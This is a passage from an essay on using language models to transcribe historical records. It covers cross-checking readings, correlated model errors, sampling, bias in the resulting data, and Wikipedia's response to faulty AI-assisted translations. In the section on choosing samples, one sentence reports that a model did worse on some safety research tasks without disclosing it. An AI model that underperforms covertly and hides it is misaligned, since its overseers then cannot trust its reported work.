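Claude and Qwen made fewer errors on average than Llama and Grok, but their corrected version was worse. The research assistant had accidentally left every field of one entry blank. That version's character error rate was 1.8%, compared with 1.4% for Qwen alone. Comparing the two corrected versions is meant to catch such mistakes. Yi expects a separate final reviewer would have done better than the researcher, who had already judged one pair. That seems likely, but the study did not test it, and all these error rates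 come from a single page.

Yi then applied the method to 105 sampled pages, after cutting out the advertisements by hand and splitting the pages into 210 columns. Claude and Qwen agreed on 80% of the fields, and Llama and Grok on 75%. Yi kept only 60 of the columns, chosen partly for their high agreement, which raised the figures to 88% and 86%. A spot check of 60 accepted fields found no errors.

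The study's figure, that agreement settles over 85% of fields, therefore applies to the easier columns. A project that needs every page should expect to review more, perhaps 20% to 25% of the fields for each pair of models. It can still use low agreement as a sign that a page needs transcribing by hand.

### Testing the estimate of unseen errors

Yi multiplies the word error rates of Claude and Qwen, 8.7% and 4.4%, and concludes that fewer than 1 in 250 accepted fields should contain an error. But the formula requires the share of *fields* that are wrong. A four-word address counts as wrong if any of its words is wrong, so the field error rate can be much higher.

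When two readings of a field differ, at least one is wrong, so the two models' field error rates must add up to at least 18.4%, the rate of disagreement. Their word error rates add up to only 13.1%. If each model got 9.2% of the fields wrong, the product of the two rates would be 0.85%, or about 1 field in 120. The true bound could be higher, because 18.4% is only the minimum for the sum.

The same reasoning for Llama and Grok gives a sum of at least 26.3% and a product of up to 1.7%. Yi multiplies the bounds for the two pairs to estimate how many errors are left at the end. With the corrected figures, the estimate is about 0.015% of fields, or one error in 18 pages like the test page, but the test page alone had two errors left.

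The two surviving errors are a reason to doubt the calculation, though they are too few to establish a rate. The calculation assumes that all four models err independently and that people settle every disagreement correctly, and neither assumption held for these errors.

### Douvillé and Taibout

One error was in the name of a Dr Douvillé, where the accent is printed as a faint dot. Qwen, Llama and Grok all wrote "Douville". Claude skipped the entry, and the research assistant also left it blank. The comparison of the two corrected versions flagged the name, but the final reviewer accepted "Douville" without noticing the missing accent.

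Yi argues that people are less prone to anchoring when they see two conflicting answers instead of one suggestion. In this case, one of the two answers was blank, so the only spelling offered was wrong. When one reading is missing, it would be safer for the reviewer to transcribe the field from the image before seeing the other reading.

The other error was in "Taibout". According to Yi, the page has a hyphen after "Tai", which the models misread as a faded letter. Claude, Qwen and Llama produced "Taitbout", while Grok produced "Taihout". Claude's and Qwen's readings matched, so nobody checked them. The researcher saw that Llama's and Grok's readings differed but chose "Taitbout", and the two corrected versions then matched.

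Yi calls Taibout a surname and attributes both errors to unclear print. But the word appears in the address of a Dr Dubuc, and Rue Taitbout is a real street in Paris. The models may well have matched the word to the street and used its usual spelling. The study did not test this, but it would explain why three models chose the same letter for an ambiguous mark. Models from different developers would probably all have learned that spelling, so a more varied set might not have helped.

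Whether "Taitbout" is an error also depends on the purpose. An exact transcription should keep the printed spelling, but a historian mapping doctors' practices needs the name of the real street. The project could record both in separate fields. The mark may also be a worn "t", in which case the three models were right and the ground truth is wrong.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

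Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in the larger group of models and 2 in the smaller. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they had different developers and designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The models are now old, but these results give no reason to expect better models to be more independent of each other.

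There are usually more ways to misread a name than the three wrong options in a multiple-choice question, so identical errors may be less common in transcription. But a faint word often has only one or two plausible misreadings, and the models may all produce the most familiar one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models are wrong about the same claim in the first place. They gave 15 open models, from five families, true and false claims from five datasets. If ρ is the correlation between two readers' errors, then

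share on which both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two readers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker reader is wrong every time the better one is.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the models' answers and trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to judge claims from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

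The two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the claims that the more accurate one got wrong. Comparing two readings of claims like these would therefore catch about 40% of errors, far fewer than if the readings' errors were independent.

### Recalculating with shared errors

If the errors are not independent, a project can replace e₂ in the formula with c, the share of the first reader's errors that the second repeats exactly:

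share of fields with an unseen error = c × e₁

If e₁ is Claude's 8.7% and the second model repeats 30% of Claude's errors, 2.6% of the fields contain an undetected error, compared with at most 0.4% if the errors were independent. In a database of 10,000 fields, that is about 260 errors instead of fewer than 40. The 30% is an illustration, but it is low compared with the measured rate at which models agree when both are wrong.

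To measure c, a project can have both models read a few pages for which it already has ground truth, then count how many of the first model's errors the second repeats with the same wrong value. If the first makes 40 errors and the second repeats 12 of them, c is 30%. The project should count names, dates and notes separately, because two models might rarely repeat each other's errors in dates but often make the same changes to old surnames.

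### Finding shared errors without ground truth

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that works without knowing the correct answers. They paired each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two had to be true. For example, they paired the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is more. A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself and must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

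Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, which shows that they share at least six errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent, and a checker without the correct answer can't distinguish these pairs from ones that both models judged correctly.

After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the test exposed 30% to 78% of the errors the models shared. A result of zero therefore doesn't mean that two models share no errors.

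A historian could use the test on a database by asking each model, in separate conversations, whether these two statements are true: "The letter names the buyer as Hale" and "The letter does not name the buyer as Hale". If a model accepts both, at least one of its answers is wrong. "The witness confirmed the debt" and "The witness denied the debt" would be a poor pair, because the witness may have done neither. The test also can't detect an error that both models make consistently, such as reading "Hale" as "Hall".

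### Adding more models

A larger panel of models helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The majority answer of 100 people served as the ground truth. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

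where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding the last four models raised it by only about 0.2.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about one unanimous answer in 10,000 would have been wrong. People often disagree about these pairs, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. Even so, a project that accepted only unanimous answers would have accepted far more wrong ones than it would if the errors were independent.

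*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a group gets the same question wrong. In a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Adding a model to a panel can therefore expose some errors that the other models share, but someone still has to work out which model is right, and each added model produces more disagreements to check.

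### Choosing the second reader

Readings can share errors because they come from similar models, use the same intermediate text or depend on the same faint print. The best second reading avoids the causes of error that matter most in the project.

| Second reading | Errors it may share with a language model's reading |
|---|---|
| The same model, run again | Anything the model consistently misreads |
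| A model from another developer | Familiar names and phrases, unclear print |
| A recogniser trained on letter shapes | Unclear print, badly cut pages |
| A person who has not seen the draft | Familiar names, unclear print |
| Printed totals or outside records | Mistakes already in the source |

Running the same model again is the weakest of these checks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students asked models difficult questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and answering these questions is harder than reading most handwriting. Still, repeated runs are better for finding doubtful words than for confirming the others. Mattingly's method uses them to find doubtful words by colouring the ones that change.

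A model from another developer is easy to add, but it should read the page itself instead of judging the first model's transcription. Model judges gave high marks to failed translations, and similar problems occur with transcriptions. In *OCR-Quality* (2025), a method based on agreement among several models scored 48.0 out of 100 at rating the quality of machine-read text, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Single models acting as judges scored 36.1 to 40.0. The agreement method was better at recognising text of intermediate quality but worse on another quality grade.

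#### A recogniser beside a language model

Because recognisers and language models work differently, their errors should overlap less than those of two systems of the same kind. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that language models sometimes repeated text endlessly, added formatting codes or switched to another script, which the older recognisers did not do. Comparing a language model's output with a recogniser's text would expose all of these errors.

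A poor recogniser, however, creates many disagreements. Yi tried older recognition software in a pilot and found its output too noisy to compare. The invented figures below show the trade-off, assuming the person settles 5% of the disagreements wrongly.

| | Second language model | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| First reading wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Second reading wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Both give the same wrong value | 1.5% | 0.2% |
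| Fields the person checks | 7% | 24% |
| Fields wrong at the end | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Using the recogniser leaves fewer errors but more than triples the checking. Most of the remaining errors are then the checker's own, so tired or hurried checking could cancel the advantage. It makes sense to use a recogniser where an undetected error would be serious, such as in names, and a second language model elsewhere.

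The two readings must also start from the image separately. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of extracting about 124,000 entries from the 1921 directory of American doctors. A program with fixed rules extracted the entries from a commercial recogniser's text. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the names and towns in the same text, then took most of the other details from the page images. The researchers matched both results with a version that two people had typed independently.

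The program failed to match 3,169 of the typed entries and Gemini failed to match 7,284. If these failures were independent, both would have missed only about 190 entries. The table that combined their results still lacked a match for 2,135. Some of these may be the typists' errors, and others may be entries that the matching method could not tell apart. But both readings depended on the same recogniser for names, so if it garbled a name, both could lose the entry. Combining the readings recovered about a third of the entries the program had missed, which is useful but far fewer than it would have recovered if the failures were independent.

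One shared mistake can also affect many entries in a directory, because every doctor listed under a town heading gets that town as an address. If the recogniser drops a heading, both readings may place the next thirty doctors in the wrong town, and comparing the readings won't reveal the error. Reviewers should therefore check the headings separately.

#### A person reading without the draft

A person who transcribes the page without seeing the draft can't be influenced by it, but this is expensive. Dahl and colleagues paid €14.70 per page for the double-typed version, compared with about €0.03 for processing by the commercial recogniser and Gemini. The €0.03 excludes the time spent building and checking the system. Even so, most projects can afford a blind human reading only for a sample or for the most important fields.

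People also make different errors from machines, though not always. For *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) had two students type 1,356 figures from old election tables. One put 72 figures in the wrong place, mostly in a neighbouring row, which a comparison with an accurate machine reading would reveal. The other misread only two figures, but one was a 42 in broken type that both the student and Amazon's table-reading software read as 12. Because the two readings agreed, only the printed total at the foot of the column exposed the error.

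#### Totals and outside records

Checking against a printed total can catch an error that every reader makes, because the total comes from a different part of the page. Zhou and Snyder had Claude models read Wisconsin election tables in two separate passes. Their system accepted a column of votes only if it added up exactly to the printed county total. Of 2,201 columns, it accepted 2,042 and withheld 41. It released the other 118 with a warning, because two readers had confirmed every figure but the printed page did not add up.

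Official returns were available for 934 of the accepted columns, and the sums matched in 933. The other column added up to 20,690 votes, but the official figure was 20,890. The matches confirm the sums but not every figure within them. One student had put six figures in the wrong rows of a column that still added up correctly.

A column's total can sometimes settle a disagreement between two readings without anyone checking the page. If the readings differ only in that one has 42 where the other has 12, and the column adds up to its total only with 42, then 42 is correct, provided that the total and all the other figures are right. If the readings differ by 30 in two places and one reading's sum is 30 too low, the total isn't enough to tell which figure to change, and someone has to look at the page.

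The size of the gap is also a clue to the error. A gap with only one nonzero digit, such as 30 or 200, suggests a single misread digit. A gap divisible by nine suggests two swapped digits, as when 54 becomes 45.

Short columns are easier to check this way. None of the 72 columns with 15 rows or fewer failed the test, while 58% of the 24 Milwaukee County columns, which each have hundreds of rows, failed. Where a book prints subtotals, checking each group of rows against its own subtotal catches more errors and narrows down where they are.

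The reader should not use the total to fill in a missing figure. In one Iowa column, a cell was destroyed and the other 75 figures added up to 267 less than the total. Zhou and Snyder left the cell blank instead of entering 267. Entering it would have made the column add up even if some of the other 75 figures were wrong, so the total could no longer serve as a check.

Many sources have no totals to check against, but an outside record can sometimes be used instead. A historian could compare the graduation years in a medical directory with a university's lists of graduates. The two records need separate origins, because if the directory's editors copied the years from the university's printed list, a mistake in that list will appear in both.

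## Deciding how much to check and what to accept

Comparing readings shows where errors are likely, but someone still has to decide how much to check. The first consideration is time, because delegating a task to a model is worthwhile only if setting it up, checking the output and fixing the errors together take less time than doing the work by hand.

### The limit that checking puts on speed

Take a project with n pages. Transcribing a page by hand takes t minutes, checking a draft of it takes c minutes, fixing the draft takes r minutes on average, and the setup takes s minutes in total. Delegation saves time if

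s + n(c + r) < nt

The speed-up is nt divided by the left-hand side. If someone checks every page, the speed-up can't exceed t/c, even with no setup and nothing to fix. For example, if a page takes 15 minutes to transcribe and 5 to check, the work can go at most three times as fast, however good the model is.

Real projects fall short of the limit. If fixing errors adds two minutes per page and setup takes ten hours, a 200-page project would need ten minutes per page, a speed-up of only 1.5. A project of fewer than 75 pages would lose time.

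A better model reduces the time spent on corrections, but the checker still has to read every line. The maximum speedup also depends on how the project would have done the work without a model. The specialists who transcribed the medieval court rolls took about an hour to transcribe a case and a quarter of an hour to check it. If checking a model's draft also took a quarter of an hour, the work could go at most four times as fast, or five times if the hand transcription would have needed checking too. People can raise this limit by checking faster, but they will probably catch fewer errors.

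### Reported and measured savings

Historians report much larger gains. Waddington has built archival databases in days that would once have taken months. *Reading for Structure* describes the guest register of the Hermitage Plantation in Georgia, which has thousands of entries in hundreds of hands across 159 pages. A model produced a rough table and people corrected it, which shortened a job of perhaps months "considerably". Neither account gives timings. Cutting three months to three days would be a thirtyfold speed-up. That is possible only if checking an entry takes less than a thirtieth of the time needed to make it by hand, or if many entries go unchecked.

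The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann (writing as 7804j), reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* that 119 articles took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. Human verification was the slowest step. He doesn't report how long such articles take without AI, so the speed-up is unknown.

The timed comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show smaller savings. The CHORUS interface saved translators about a third of their time, though only compared with an ordinary AI chat window. Automatic error marks saved translators 2% to 12% of their time, and suggested themes saved workers no time.

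Yi measured the checking work in decisions, not hours. For the 60 columns of the French medical directories, people reviewed 1,601 disagreements between Claude and Qwen and 1,857 between Llama and Grok, then corrected 991 fields when they compared the two resulting versions. That makes 4,449 decisions for 13,595 fields, or about one for every three fields. Typing every field twice would have meant more than 27,000 entries, but choosing between two readings of a faint name can take longer than typing a clear one.

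A project can get a more useful figure by timing its own staff on ten pages done by hand and ten similar pages done with the model, including time spent correcting the model's output.

### What a clean sample proves

Checking only some of the pages raises the limit on speed. If people check one page in five, checking takes an average of one minute per page instead of five, and the limit in the example rises from three to fifteen. But the errors on the other four pages remain. With a draft error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 70%, checking a fifth of the pages lowers the overall rate only to 1.72%. A sample is useful mainly for measuring the error rate, so that people can decide whether the unchecked pages are good enough.

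Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that there are none in the rest. If a share p of all fields is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen fields are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 60 clean fields the limit is 4.9%. Supporting a claim that at most 0.4% of fields are wrong takes about 750 clean fields.

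Yi's spot check of the French directories covered 60 fields, one from each column, chosen at random from those that Claude and Qwen agreed on. None was wrong. That result is compatible with the error rate of at most 0.4% that Yi had predicted, but also with a rate of 4.9%. If 2% of the accepted fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors 30% of the time. The models agreed on 11,294 fields in these columns, so a rate of 0.4% would mean about 45 errors, and a rate of 4.9% about 550.

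If the sample contains errors, it has to be larger to support the same claim. The table gives approximate sample sizes at 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.4% or more | 750 | 1,190 | 1,570 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |

The project should choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding fields until the result looks good may get that result by chance.

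These figures also hold only if the checker notices every error in the sample. A checker who catches only 60% of errors could find none in 60 fields even if the true rate were about 8%. It therefore makes sense to use slow methods on the sample, such as transcribing each field from the image before looking at the model's version. These methods are practical even for a large project because the necessary sample hardly grows with the collection.

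### Choosing what to sample

To find omissions, such as a skipped death in the Havana registers, the checker has to start from randomly chosen pages, because a sample of database rows can't include a missing row.

Filters cause a similar problem. For a study of American newspapers around the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, Ferrara reduced 524,458 pages to the 11,011 that mentioned Chinese people, because sending them all to a leading model would have cost too much. Checking some of the 11,011 can't show what the filter dropped, such as a page on which recognition software had garbled the key word. If one discarded page in a thousand was relevant, the study lost more than 500 relevant pages. To rule that out, a checker would have to read a sample of about 3,000 discarded pages and find none that were relevant.

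Errors also cluster. One badly photographed page may contain fifty, so checking sixty fields from a single page reveals little about the others. Yi avoided this problem by sampling one field from each column, and had earlier drawn pages from all 20 annual volumes in proportion to their length. But the clean sample is no evidence about the 150 columns Yi had discarded.

Each type of document needs its own sample. A collection might have 9,000 fields from printed forms, of which 0.5% are wrong, and 1,000 from handwritten letters, of which 12% are wrong. The overall error rate of 1.65% would look harmless, even though the letters contained nearly three quarters of the errors. A random sample of 300 fields would include only about 30 from the letters, too few to measure their error rate. Sampling 300 fields of each type would clearly show how much worse the letters are.

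Names, dates, numbers and negations deserve extra checks because one wrong word can change what a document proves. A letter of 300 words may contain only a dozen of them, so a project can often check every one and sample the rest. A simple program can list dates outside the period a register covers, sums whose digits differ between source and translation, and every source sentence that contains a negative word. A person can then check that the translation keeps each negative, for example in a statement that a witness did not pay.

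A sample is evidence only about the model, instructions and kind of text it came from. OKA's evaluation found substantial differences between models, and OKA changed which ones it recommended. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some research tasks and that its output did not disclose this. A project that changes its model or moves from parish registers to court records should therefore draw a new sample.

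### Matching the tolerance to the use

The same draft can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

| Use | Most damaging error | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | A misread name that hides a document | Search for names known to be in the sources and count the misses |
| Statistical dataset | Errors related to what the historian is studying | Compare a random sample with the sources, group by group |
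| Quotation | Any change of wording | Check every quoted passage against the image |
| Critical edition | Any change at all, or lost evidence from the manuscript | Check every character, more than once |

A search index can tolerate many errors because important words tend to recur. If a model misreads 10% of words at random, a search has a 10% chance of missing a name that occurs once in a document, but only a 0.1% chance of missing one that occurs three times. Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same error every time, such as always reading "Hale" as "Hall".

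Quotations need complete checking, but there are few of them. Checking 40 quotations in an article at five minutes each takes less than three and a half hours, even if the historian found them by searching a million unchecked pages.

Even a transcription with every character correct is not enough for an edition, because it can omit a change of ink or an erased line that shows when somebody altered a charter. The University of Washington Department of History's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) warns that transcription platforms such as Transkribus poorly support diplomatics, the study of how documents were made and transmitted.

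Problems arise when people use a text for something it wasn't made for. A historian may quote from a search index, or count deaths in a table made to map addresses. The Washington committee asks scholars to publish a description of the transcription process with every dataset, including how far they validated it, the error rates and what the transcription leaves out. Later users can then judge whether the data suit their question.

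### Errors that average out and errors that don't

*Reading for Structure* argues that "good enough" data often suffices. A mostly correct table can be enough for studying where the plantation's visitors came from and how often they came, especially when the alternative is no table at all. This is reasonable, and the project did have people review the model's output. But whether a mostly correct table is enough depends on the kind of errors that remain and the statistic being calculated.

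Random errors in individual records often have little effect on an average. If a model misreads the ages of 5% of 1,000 prisoners by ten years, and is as likely to read them too high as too low, the average age will usually change by less than a tenth of a year.

Shares are less reliable. Suppose 10% of the prisoners were foreign and the model puts 5% of each group in the other. It misses 5% of the foreigners but adds 5% of the much larger group of locals, so the measured share rises to 14%. More data won't correct this, but a historian who has measured both error rates can calculate the true share.

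Random errors can also hide a relationship. In a study of how prisoners' sentences varied with age, misread ages would make the link look weaker than it was. If true ages have a standard deviation of ten years and the errors have one of five years, the estimated slope will be about 20% too small.

Errors related to the variable under study are more dangerous because they can create a pattern. In an invented example, two clerks kept a prison's registers, and most of the enslaved prisoners appear in the second clerk's volumes, where the ink has faded.

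| | First clerk | Second clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths on the page | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths the model finds | 95 | 70 |
| Death rate in the database | 9.5% | 7.0% |

The death rates were identical, but in the database enslaved prisoners appear less likely to die. The difference is statistically significant, and a larger database would only make the false result look more certain. Ferrara warns that errors in model-generated data are often systematic and that the usual standard errors may not reveal the bias. Changing the model or the instruction can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

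In the guest register, the model might read Boston and New York more reliably than the names of small towns. The table would then overstate how many visitors came from large cities, which the project was partly meant to measure. If the model misreads a town, the error can also spread to every ditto mark below it. *Reading for Structure* gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether either happened.

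Checking a random sample by hand can correct such a bias as well as detect it. Suppose a model finds 800 deaths among 10,000 prisoners, a rate of 8%. A historian reads the original entries for 500 of the prisoners and finds 52 deaths, of which the model had found 41. The model missed deaths for 11 of the 500 prisoners, or 2.2%. Adding this to the model's 8% gives a corrected rate of 10.2%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The 500 hand-checked entries alone would give a margin of 2.7 points. Even incomplete model data can therefore be useful if the historian checks enough of it against the source. To compare enslaved and free prisoners, the historian needs a separate sample and correction for each group.

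The most direct test is to run the whole analysis on both the machine-produced data and human-coded data, then compare the results. Ferrara describes a project on American vehicle registrations whose pipeline cut critical errors in reading tables from around 40% to under 1%. The project's final results also matched those from human-coded data, which is better evidence than the error rate alone that the data were good enough.

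### Wikipedia translations that outran their review

OKA has published about 10,000 translated articles in three years, with 80 translators. In early 2026, other Wikipedia editors began finding errors in them. According to 404 Media, a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book that doesn't mention the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs from unrelated material. One editor spot-checked the first few translations on a list and found more swapped sources and unsourced sentences.

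An OKA job advertisement called for 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size, for up to 40 hours' work. At 40 hours, that is two to eight hours per article. The articles in OKA's own evaluation took about nine hours each, although they may have been longer than usual. Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota, but he acknowledges that some of the bad cases came from translators whose output was unusually high for the hours they had worked, which he now treats as a warning sign.

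Zimmermann also says that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for such problems. That figure counts only the problems someone noticed and reported, so the share of articles with errors could be much higher. The editor's spot check suggests that it is higher, but it covered only a few articles from the top of a list, not a random sample. Finding no invented citations in 300 randomly chosen articles would support a figure below 1%.

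Volunteers could hardly recheck everything. At one hour per article, 10,000 articles would occupy one person full-time for nearly five years, so the editors changed who has to do the checking. An OKA translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification is blocked if another example is found. Editors may then delete the translator's work without disproving each claim, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

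OKA added a second model that compares each finished translation with its source, which may well catch omissions and mistranslations. In the most serious case, according to Zimmermann, a translator had added material to the text, with an irrelevant citation. Comparing the two texts could reveal the addition, but someone would still have to open the cited book to check the citation.

On 20 March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned all editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that editors voted 40 to 2 for the ban, which has exceptions for basic copy-editing and some translation. Both exceptions require human review, and translators must know both languages well enough to spot mistakes. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the previous guideline had only banned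 using language models to write new articles from scratch.

Even with the rule in place, volunteers still compare suspicious passages with their sources, according to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026). In an article on a beetle, the German and French sources were real but irrelevant, and the French one was about a different organism. Software that detects AI writing helps volunteers decide where to look, but a high score alone does not justify speedy deletion. When volunteers find a bad passage, their guide suggests checking the same editor's other recent additions, which is a sensible use of limited time when errors cluster by editor.

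A project can also reduce how much text needs review. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a plan for 1,000 Welsh biographies of people in film, television and music. The summary boxes and images come directly from Wikidata, a database that already holds information in Welsh, so no model has to translate them and reviewers don't have to check them for new mistakes. Any mistakes already in Wikidata will carry over.

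### Whether people can keep up

Humphries thinks historians can't keep pace with agents that do years of work in minutes. His main evidence is the Yale sketchbook. GPT-6.2 Astra named the artist in 22 minutes, while a museum curator had worked on the same question over several years. When critics doubted that the puzzle was typical of historical research, Humphries replied that a professional historian had tackled it as part of his job. He sees a parallel with mathematics and software, where experts also dismissed AI's early successes as untypical, but he accepts that the humanities may not follow the same course.

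He is clearly right about the speed of searching, but confirming the answer didn't require repeating the search. Humphries could order one diary and compare it with the drawings, which is far less work than going through hundreds of names. Breen's preference for problems with a clear proof also rests on answers being easier to check than to find.

An agent could produce answers faster than historians can confirm them. At 22 minutes each, it could produce more than 20 in a working day. If a historian needs a day to confirm each one, a year of checking would cover about ten days of the agent's output. Mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof, but someone has to go to the library to consult an undigitised diary. Historians will therefore have to choose which answers to confirm. They don't have to accept the rest, which they can leave unpublished or label as unconfirmed.

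### Which judgements should stay human

Hitchcock (2026), in *History is a human craft*, argues that people should insist on interpreting the past themselves, though they may use technology to help. The Washington committee goes further and calls it a category error to think that a language model could perform historical work. It advises against using models to form research questions, review the literature or write.

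Part of the committee's case is that models can't produce arguments that go beyond their training data. This claim looks weaker than it did in December 2025. Within a year, GPT-6.2 Astra had identified an artist whom no published work had named, and *No More Muddling Through* (Humphries, 2026) said that models could now replicate human research from end to end. Breen expects historians who work with the best models to advance interpretation as well as factual knowledge.

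The committee also argues that history benefits from many viewpoints, and that a historian who hands over the writing may gradually lose their own. Ferrara makes a similar point about economists, that if everyone puts the same questions to the same tools and adopts the answers, the field will lose its variety of thought. Better models would not remove this problem, and might make it worse by giving people fewer reasons to disagree with them.

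In practice, reading is hard to separate from interpretation. *Reading for Structure* assigns the reading to the model and the thinking to the historians. But several visitors sometimes signed on one line of the guest register, and counting them as one party or as separate visits affects every later total. The Washington committee accepts models for turning text into tables, with more caution the less the source already resembles a table. It warns that a poor set of categories can make dubious findings look authoritative. A historian can keep control of such decisions by writing the categories and the rules for awkward cases before the model starts, and having it flag entries that fit none of them.

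### Skills that checking depends on

The Washington committee, chaired by the historian Margaret O'Mara, also objects to delegating routine work, because historians gain expertise in an archive through long contact with its documents, including transcribing and translating them. Students who hand these tasks to models may never acquire the skills they need to check the models' work. Waddington's experience with *Der Giftpilz* supports the point about checking. She remarks that only the people who least need the tool can see failures like ChatGPT's.

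The committee's recommendations are somewhat less strict than this objection suggests. The committee allows machine transcription with validation. It advises against machine translation in general, but tolerates it as a rough draft from a language the researcher knows, provided the researcher returns to the original for all serious use. It makes no exception for a language the researcher can't read, because the researcher couldn't confirm the quality. So what the committee accepts depends largely on whether the researcher could have done the work unaided, which makes learning to do it more important.

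In *Generative AI and the Generous Historian*, Budd (2026) says he told his first-year students that writing with AI is like using a machine to lift weights, which makes the lifting easy but builds no muscle. He still thinks composing text with AI teaches no new skills, but he regrets how he put it. A report by the group History UK had suggested that students use AI because they expect to need it in their careers, and that historians were not teaching them how to use it. Hitchcock wants historians who use a model in the classroom to decline most of its offers to do the work.

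The strength of the objection depends on who is delegating. A palaeographer who has read court rolls for thirty years loses little by letting a model draft the next thousand, but a doctoral student who has never read one could not tell whether the draft was any good. If researchers refused all delegation, many registers would remain unread. The concern about skill is plausible, but the arguments for it rest on teaching experience and research into students' learning in general, not on measurements of whether correcting a model's transcriptions makes people worse at reading old handwriting.

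A project can reduce the risk by having students who need the practice transcribe the sampled pages without seeing the model's version. A specialist then reviews their work. The reviewed transcriptions serve as ground truth, and the students learn the handwriting. Transcribing a sample of 60 pages at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours, which is short enough to fit into a course.

A department could also test whether skills are declining. One group of students would transcribe by hand for a term while another corrected AI drafts. Both groups would then look for the same planted errors in unfamiliar pages.
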